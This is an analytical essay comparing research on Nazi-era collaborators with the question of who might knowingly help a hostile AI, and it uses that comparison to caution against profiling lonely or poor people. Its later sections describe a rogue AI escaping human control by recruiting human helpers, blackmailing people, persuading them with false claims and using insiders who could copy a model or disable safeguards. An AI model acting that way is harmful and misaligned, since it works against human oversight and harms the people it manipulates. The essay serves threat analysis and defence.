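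Members of the SS remained different from the population. They were younger than other party members, and an unusually large number were born between about 1905 and 1912. They were also better educated, and more of them worked in academic, legal or medical professions. Nazi insignia appear in 39 per cent of their membership portraits, compared with 30 per cent of other members'. The economists identified these men partly from an SS gazette that recorded ranks and promotions, so officers are probably over-represented, as they are in Gutmann's sample of neutral volunteers.

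### Following neighbours, colleagues and relatives

The German cards contain the names, addresses and joining dates that the published Norwegian figures lack. For each municipality, Bosshart and colleagues found the first person to join and charted when others followed. They did the same for people who shared a municipality, industry and occupational rank, and for people who shared a municipality and surname. In all three kinds of group, others began joining soon after the first member, and the rate of joining peaked within five years.

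The party also grew mostly in places where it already had members. About 48 per cent of municipalities had at least one recorded member in January 1933, and only 56 per cent did by 1939, although millions of people had joined in between.

This is weaker evidence of personal influence than it may seem. The calculation includes only people who eventually joined, all of them by definition after the first member. A local factory closure or a persuasive speaker could have brought in several relatives without any of them recruiting another. The economists acknowledge that they cannot separate influence from such shared causes.

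After March 1933, Nazi Party membership grew faster in municipalities that already had a party member, and faster still if one of those members was a teacher. The extra growth came to 0.9 per cent of the population. Places with a teacher in the party may already have had more members, but the result resembles the French finding that collaboration was more common where respected veterans had served under Pétain.

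In the German debate, the sociologist Reinhard Bendix put forward a version of the marginality thesis in 1952, arguing that the Nazis appealed mostly to people on the fringes of society, typically non-voters. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *Bowling for fascism*, argue that Germany's dense network of clubs and associations helped the party grow because it brought more people face to face with persuasive party members, whom an isolated person would have met less often.

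The founders may still have been unusual. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who joined the Nazi Party*, Matthias Weigand, one of the economists who studied the cards, compared the party's growth to a riot, in which "the first person throwing the stone is always the radical". His colleague Luis Bosshart added that their research does not examine what members believed. A radical need not be poor, criminal or friendless. The cards can test only the first of these, by class, and the early members ranked above the average.

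### German soldiers and their fathers

The German membership cards leave out the father's occupation, so they cannot be used to test for downward mobility. To test for this, Blum and de Bromhead (2017), in *Rise and Fall in the Third Reich*, instead used files on 13,962 soldiers and non-commissioned officers, most of them conscripts from north-western Germany. The files include men who never joined a Nazi organisation as well as those who did. For most men, they give the father's occupation, the occupation the son had trained for and the one he practised.

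The economists ranked occupations from 1 for unskilled work to 5 for the professions and subtracted the father's rank from the son's. A tailor's son who became a teacher scores +1. In the whole sample, 27 per cent of men had risen and 26 per cent had fallen. After adjusting for age, schooling, district and the father's rank, they found that party members had climbed 0.21 of a rank further than non-members, or about one extra rank for every five members. For SS men the difference was 0.27.

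Members also came from better-off families. The odds of joining the party were almost twice as high for sons of professional or semi-professional men as for sons of unskilled or semi-skilled workers.

The party might have rewarded its members with good jobs, in which case their success would not show what kind of men joined. The occupation a man had trained for helps to test this, because men joined at 27 on average and most had chosen their occupation before then. Members had trained for work 0.16 of a rank higher, relative to their fathers, than non-members had. After the economists accounted for that early rise, the remaining difference was 0.08, which could be due to chance. The results were similar when they left out men who were under 18 when Hitler took power, whose training the regime might have influenced.

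Members had apparently been moving up before they joined, which is the opposite of what the claim about *déclassé* recruits predicts. Men who joined before 1931 had the largest early rise, but this group must be very small, since only about 300 men in the sample were party members.

The sample leaves out officers, who would probably raise the members' average, and men whom the army rejected as unfit, who might lower it. Members could also have a higher average even if a minority of them had lost social standing. The same files record criminal convictions, according to *Upward mobility of Nazi party members during the Third Reich* (2019), so they could be used to test another claim about misfits.

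The two German studies disagree about religion. Among the soldiers, Catholics had about half the Protestants' odds of belonging to the party and less than a third of their odds of belonging to the SS. Bosshart and colleagues found no religious difference within counties before 1933. But they had to estimate each member's religion from his first name, the county census and the number of local churches. Two men named Karl in the same village get the same estimate even if one is Catholic and the other Protestant, which would hide much of any real difference between Catholics and Protestants.

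The soldiers' files are better evidence on this point and support a small part of Sartre's argument. German Catholics had their own political party and associations, and strong ties to such a community seem to have kept people out.

### The six cases side by side

In the table, "no data" means that the studies discussed here provide no usable result for the group as a whole.

| Case and records | Who is missing | Low class | Downward mobility | Criminal record | Mental abnormality | Weak ties |
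|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark: party forms, court statistics and surveys | Some early members; nine in ten male Nazis from the court files | Party: no population comparison. German service: many unemployed | No data | Party: no reliable data. Convicted non-Nazis: well above average | Probably average, but no comparison group | Few data; broken homes more common among convicted non-Nazis than in the German minority |
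| Norway: treason statistics | About a quarter of party members, including the dead and many of the young | No reliable data | No data | Roughly average | No representative data | No data on individuals |
| Netherlands and Belgium: trial and investigation files | Nearly all suspects, because the samples are small | Antwerp helpers: mainly traders and clerks | Antwerp: below their fathers, but no comparison group | Individual cases only | Serious offenders seemed weak-willed; no comparison group | Amsterdam: some friendships outside the party, some isolation |
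| Marseille and Toulouse: trial files and interviews | People who refused recruiters; 40 to 50 per cent of the Toulouse Milice | Mixed; many late recruits unemployed | Individual cases only | Common in some gangs; no overall count | No representative data | Marseille: often weak. Toulouse: many relatives in the Milice |
| France: intelligence list | Most PPF members; anyone the informants missed | No data | No data | No data | No data | No more likely than average to have left their birthplace |
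| Neutral countries: SS officers' files | Rejected applicants; most ordinary soldiers | No | No count, but many had good careers | No data | No data | Good social position, but hostile to their country's politics |

The evidence is thinnest on downward mobility and mental abnormality. The German soldiers are the only large group of members with both recorded fathers' occupations and a suitable comparison group. The psychiatrists examined few people and knew what those people had done.

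### What each role attracted

Much of the variation in the table follows from what people were asked to do. Business with the Germans attracted established contractors and tradesmen, and in Norway and France most of those caught profiting from it had not joined the cause. The SS wanted educated leaders and found them in both Germany and the neutral countries. Danish guard units attracted men who needed wages. Informers were the group most likely to have been in trouble with the law.

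Recruiters influenced who joined each organisation as much as recruits did. A selective organisation looks respectable partly because it turns people away, and some of those people collaborate elsewhere. Emiel Thonon, for example, got a job with the Antwerp Gestapo after the Flemish SS rejected him.

### Early and late joiners

People of higher status tended to join the Nazi parties of Denmark, Norway and Germany earlier than others. In south-western France the clearest change was in motive, as idealists gave way to men avoiding forced labour. The Netherlands is a partial exception because it banned civil servants from joining the NSB before the war.

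The later recruits, however, differed between the two countries. In Germany they came to resemble the general population, while the last Danes to enter German service were much more likely than average to have a criminal conviction. This may be partly because joining the Nazi party after 1933 could help a German's standing with his neighbours, while entering German service in 1944 could ruin a Dane's. The Danes' need for wages may also explain part of the difference.

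The German evidence helps test Christiansen's theory that strong disapproval leaves only the insensitive and the desperate willing to break a norm. The theory correctly predicts that recruits became more ordinary as joining became more acceptable. It also suggests that many of those who joined in the 1920s, when the party was tiny, would be troubled people. But the early members were more middle-class than average, and the few in the soldiers' files had risen furthest above their fathers.

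Christiansen could reply that the disapproval that matters comes from the people closest to a man. An office clerk in 1928 may have had colleagues who shared his views, whatever the rest of the country thought. This is plausible and consistent with the clustering of members by town and occupation. But if so, nobody can predict who will join from national opinion alone.

### Where the cases conflict

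Non-Nazi Danes convicted of collaboration had far more previous convictions than other men, while Norwegian collaborators had about as many as expected. Norway's law probably explains much of this difference, because it covered thousands of passive members, who had fewer earlier convictions than active collaborators.

The evidence on downward mobility is also mixed. Flemish helpers of the Antwerp Gestapo had a lower social position than their fathers, while members of the German party had done better than other men from similar families. About a quarter of the German soldiers had fallen below their father's social position, which gives a rough idea of what was normal. The share among Van Eetvelde's helpers may well have been higher, but without a count for other Antwerp men, the size of the difference is unknown.

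The sharpest disagreement is over social ties, since Jankowski describes loners while the Toulouse Milice included families. The conflict arises partly because "misfit" can mean either someone who stands apart from the majority or someone who is alone. Close-knit groups such as Sabiani's clients and the Flemish nationalists are some evidence that collaborators were misfits in the first sense, but strong evidence against the second.

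Officials rarely recorded the information needed to judge whether collaborators were social misfits. According to Statistisk Sentralbyrå, the Norwegian treason form had a question about whether a person's marriage had ended in connection with the punishment, but nobody answered it. The Danish Nazi party's forms list members' clubs and unions, but Djursaa found very little comparable material on members of other Danish parties. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a Nazi who belonged to one choral society was unusually isolated or a typical Dane.

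## Predicting who would knowingly serve a hostile AI

A hostile AI is one that pursues its own aims against human control and interests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and common as humans, such a system would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world, and on human industry for energy and hardware. Many of its helpers might not know what they were working for. Wartime collaborators knew whom they were serving, so evidence about them is a guide only to people who would help the AI knowing that it opposes human control.

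No data exist on people who would knowingly serve a hostile AI, so predictions about them have to be based on the wartime records, research into modern extremists, and scattered evidence of how people behave towards today's AI systems.

### Four kinds of helper

The Germans got different kinds of people for different jobs, and a hostile AI probably would too. Its knowing helpers might include believers, people working for pay, people escaping trouble, and insiders with useful access.

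Believers, who want the hostile AI to win, most closely resemble the SS officers from neutral countries and the early members of the Nazi parties. These people were mostly educated or middle-class, so the thesis that collaborators were social misfits fits them least well.

The misfit thesis better describes people who help for money. Many Danish guards had been unemployed, and the Dutchmen who hunted Jews for a bounty had often failed at other work. AI agents can already post tasks and pay humans to do them on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July; its writer joined mostly out of curiosity. One agent that was helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low (Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual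 labor tasks*).

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 of the site's listings and found that about a third had come through software channels, though a person may have been behind some of these. The median pay was $25. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings three months later, nearly all from the same site, and found that almost half required action in the physical world. These figures show that strangers will run errands for an unknown client, but they are poor evidence about who would knowingly serve an AI, because the site labelled almost every client as human and workers could not tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them.

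Other helpers would be trying to get out of trouble, like the Frenchmen who joined the Milice to avoid forced labour, or Eugeen Dirckx and Ans van Dijk, who changed sides after the Germans arrested them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a rogue AI could obtain blackmail material. The people it could blackmail may look settled to everyone else.

Because of their position, insiders such as an engineer at an AI company or an official who oversees one could do more for a hostile system than many people running errands. Maurice Papon and the contractors who built for the Germans were useful for the same reason during the war. Spies and employees who betrayed their employers would be a closer comparison. The evidence on insiders is the weakest of all, because the wartime studies concentrate on people who joined organisations and the modern research discussed below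 concerns violent extremists.

### People who would welcome a successor

Some people already publicly argue that AI should replace humanity, a view known as AI successionism. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 where most attendees seemed to hold some version of this view. The organiser, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe and that humans are merely its present carriers. If AI could spread consciousness further and create kinds of value that humans cannot imagine, he thinks people should let it.

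Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, compares AIs to children, whom a parent should not expect to be able to switch off (Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes scenarios in which people have darker motives, such as punishing humanity for past atrocities or ending human suffering by wiping out humanity.

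Vox's writer objects that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which humans could be worth less than their replacements. A successionist might answer that future AIs would count as someone too, but that is true only if they would be conscious, which nobody has established.

Holding this view is also very different from serving a hostile AI. Faggella, as quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, defines a "worthy successor" as one so wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the writer would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly separate individuals, and he also asks whether they would be conscious and care about art. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. A system that gained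 power by lying and killing might repel most of them. But a researcher from a major AI company told Vox that he would accept human extinction, because AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit.

The guests in New York included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy, so they were not outcasts. Like Franz Riedweg, the well-educated Swiss SS man, they had done well in a society while rejecting one of its basic assumptions. However, an invitation-only symposium selects for success, much as promotion in the SS did, and an unemployed man who posts the same opinions online would not have been invited.

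No survey appears to have asked people whether they would welcome replacement by AI or help to bring it about. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults, found that 25 per cent were not at all concerned about AI dominating humans. The consultancy Public First found that 23 per cent of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. Neither figure measures support for replacing humans with AI, since a person can be unconcerned because they think AI could never dominate anyone, or favour superintelligence because they expect humans to control it.

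### Why a real difference can still predict badly

Suppose that 0.5 per cent of a population would knowingly help a hostile AI, and that some group, such as people with few friends, makes up 10 per cent of the population and has a representation ratio of 3. In a city of 100,000 adults the numbers would be:

| | In the group | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Never join | 9,850 | 89,650 | 99,500 |
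| All | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The group supplies 30 per cent of the 500 joiners, and its members are almost four times as likely to join as other people. A historian who later studied the joiners would be right to call the group heavily over-represented. But 98.5 per cent of its members never join, and anyone who watched only this group would miss the other 350 joiners.

Even a far better test would flag mostly innocent people. If it picked out 90 per cent of the joiners and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 450 joiners and 4,975 innocent people, so about one in twelve of those flagged would be a real joiner. For half of them to be real joiners, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 220. The joining rate of 0.5 per cent is invented, and if the true rate were lower, an even smaller share of those flagged would be real joiners.

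No existing test of extremists has shown anything like this accuracy. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six tools that professionals use to judge whether someone may commit extremist violence. None of the studies assessed people first and then waited to see what they did. One tool's scores matched outcomes fairly well, but researchers had applied it to people whose outcomes were already known.

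### Norwegian extremists with criminal records

The marginality thesis looks much stronger among recent right-wing extremists in Norway. *What Is the Background of Right-Wing Extremists in Norway?* (2019), a report by the country's police security service (PST), describes 109 people who worried the service in 2018. Of these, 83 per cent had an entry in the national database of criminal cases, and just under 70 per cent had one before they became radical. More than half were unemployed, 42 per cent had problems with drugs or alcohol, and 46 per cent had a history of difficulties such as bullying, loneliness or a troubled childhood.

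Criminal records were much less common among members of Quisling's party. Of the men Norway punished for treason after the war, only 7.9 per cent had an earlier conviction. People may be entered in a database without being convicted, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Sampling could explain much of the difference. The treason statistics cover about three-quarters of a party's members, whereas the security service listed people it already considered worrying. The service says its priorities influenced the sample. It was looking for people who accepted violence or were willing to use it, and a violent past is an obvious reason to suspect someone of either. It can also remove people from its files after five years without new information, so a quiet sympathiser is more likely to disappear from them than someone the police keep arresting.

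The report gives no figure for Norwegians in general, so the size of the bias is unknown. If 30 per cent of comparable people had an entry in the database, and extremists were no different before they became radical, then selection alone could raise the share to 70 per cent only if the service was about 5.4 times as likely to notice an extremist with an entry as one without. It would then have missed at least four-fifths of the extremists without an entry. A service that watches for violence might well miss that many, but nobody knows whether this one did.

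The unemployment figure is even harder to interpret, because it is from 2018 and many of the 109 had become radical years earlier. Of those aged 25 or over, 93 per cent had worked at some point. Some may have lost their jobs because of their politics.

Comparing people within the sample is safer, since all of them had come to PST's attention. PST classed 37 per cent of the 109 as "radicalisers", people who drew others in. They were somewhat better educated than the rest, more likely to have jobs, and less likely to have mental illnesses, drug problems or criminal records. Early and late members of the wartime movements differed in a similar way.

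Part of the marginality is probably real. Norway's right-wing extremist movement today is small and widely condemned, while Quisling's party was for a time the only legal one and could hand out posts. Christiansen's theory about disapproval would therefore predict more troubled recruits in the modern movement. The two samples differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from disapproval and how much from the service's choice of whom to watch.

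### Commitment, contacts and access

Other facts about a person might be better predictors than poverty or loneliness. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, pooled 127 studies from democratic countries. The table gives some of the correlations they found with radical behaviour, from lesser political violence to terrorism. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

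| Characteristic | Correlation with radical behaviour |
|---|---|
| More education | −0.04 |
| Receiving welfare | 0.06 |
| Weak attachment to society | 0.11 |
| Unemployment | 0.19 |
| Friends who support or take part in deviance | 0.30 |
| Radical attitudes | 0.30 |
| Online contact with extremists | 0.31 |
| Criminal record | 0.35 |
| Recent job loss | 0.37 |
| Earlier imprisonment | 0.63 |

Weak attachment to society, which is close to what Sartre had in mind, is a poor predictor. Attitudes, contacts and a recent crisis such as losing a job are better predictors. The strong results for crime and prison give the marginality thesis some support, but the outcome being predicted is itself mostly violent crime, and someone who helped a hostile AI from an office might never be violent. The figures for weak attachment, online contact, job loss and imprisonment rest on only two results each.

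In surveys of people's willingness to act, radical intentions correlated more strongly with commitment to a cause (0.43) and past activism (0.33) than with unemployment (0.06). Most of these surveys measured everything at the same time, so they cannot show that the commitment came before the intentions. Even among people with radical views, fewer than 1 per cent ever commit political violence, according to Wolfowicz and colleagues.

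The Danish courts' figures support this too. Among men convicted of serving Germany, party members were far more over-represented than men with a criminal record were. Party membership is a good predictor because a member already believed in the cause, knew others who had joined, and was easy for a recruiter to find.

Research on peaceful activism helps separate these influences. Among volunteers accepted for Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi, those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in that they belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had closer ties to other participants. Because all of them had applied, the comparison shows who follows through on a belief but little about who comes to hold it. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, report that a key reason people join protests is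 that someone they know asks them.

Access determines what a person could do for a hostile AI, but has no obvious connection with willingness to serve one. It may still help predict who ends up doing so, since a capable system would have most reason to approach people who could be useful. The Germans did the same when they offered Dirckx a job after he betrayed his resistance group.

### What an AI recruiter might change

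An AI could recruit people itself. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and humans argued for British policy positions in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems shifted opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters who had prepared for weeks and could win cash prizes. Of the people who at first opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

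The advantage seems to come from volume. An AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A person whom an AI had persuaded with false claims about its intentions would be a dupe rather than a knowing helper.

Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the donation experiment's effect had disappeared after about four and a half months. But an AI could use the first few hours to get a person to do one thing, or keep talking to the same person for months. The experiments tested neither approach. Their subjects were paid volunteers, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is a far smaller step than helping an enemy of humanity.

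The results also give little reason to single out misfits. Hackenburg and colleagues examined 49 subgroups, defined by characteristics such as age, politics and psychology, and AI had a clear advantage over human persuaders in 45 of them.

Attachment may bind people to an AI more strongly than argument does. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users organised a protest called Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) attributes the protest partly to dependence on the model for work and partly to emotional bonds, and reports that some users felt grief and betrayal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 6,262 posts, about 11 per cent of those it could code, as concerning collective action. Because these users were defending a commercial product they liked, their protest is evidence that people can be loyal to an AI, but not that they would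 stay loyal to one they knew to be hostile.

### How far the wartime comparison holds

Germany had an occupying army. It could draft, arrest and pay people, and until 1943 many Europeans expected it to win. A hostile AI might start with none of these advantages. It would attract few careerists and few people trying to escape its power, leaving mainly believers and paid helpers. That could change quickly if the AI seemed to be winning, just as Quisling's party grew fastest once it had German backing.

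Wartime parties also recruited in public. People joined after relatives, colleagues and, in parts of France, probably respected veterans had done so. An AI could approach each person privately, with no local branch or visible members to follow. This would remove one of the main ways such movements grew, though the Keep4o users found one another without a party. If the AI could contact everyone, contact with a recruiter would also be nearly useless for predicting who would serve it.

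Secrecy might also affect who joins because a person who helps an AI from home, and tells nobody, faces none of the open disapproval that Christiansen thought so important. The people who knowingly help could therefore be more ordinary than the guards of 1944, although conscience would presumably still stop many others.

Many Nazi collaborators thought of themselves as patriots with a better plan for their country. Someone who served an AI against all humans could not easily claim a similar motive unless, like the successionists, they believed in a cause larger than humanity.

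The comparison is still worth making because the wartime records concern real choices, often made at great personal risk, by tens of thousands of people. Surveys about AI record opinions, and participants in persuasion experiments are asked to give only a rating or a few pence. Some of the wartime patterns, such as the link between the work on offer and the people it attracted, do not depend on an occupying army. The share of people who joined did depend on the occupation, so it cannot be used to predict how many would serve a hostile AI.

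### The cost of suspecting the lonely and the poor

About one in five Norwegians feels lonely, according to PST. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of adults would knowingly help a hostile AI, and that 40 per cent of these helpers were lonely, twice the share in the population. Among a million adults, an authority that treated loneliness as a warning sign would suspect 200,000 people, of whom 198,000 would never help, and would miss 3,000 of the 5,000 who would.

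These errors would harm the people under suspicion. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues list the consequences of overestimating risk, including more surveillance, stigma and unjustified repression. Wolfowicz and colleagues add that stigmatising a community can make radicalisation more likely. The Amsterdam factory worker informed on his workmates after they had tormented him for being a Nazi. He had joined the party, whereas lonely or poor people would be suspected of something they had not done.

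Suspecting the poor would also draw attention away from the people who could do the most damage, such as AI company employees who can copy a model or switch off a safeguard. A profile based on unemployment would miss all of them because they have jobs. Their company knows who they are, and it can require a second person's approval for such acts without judging anyone's character.
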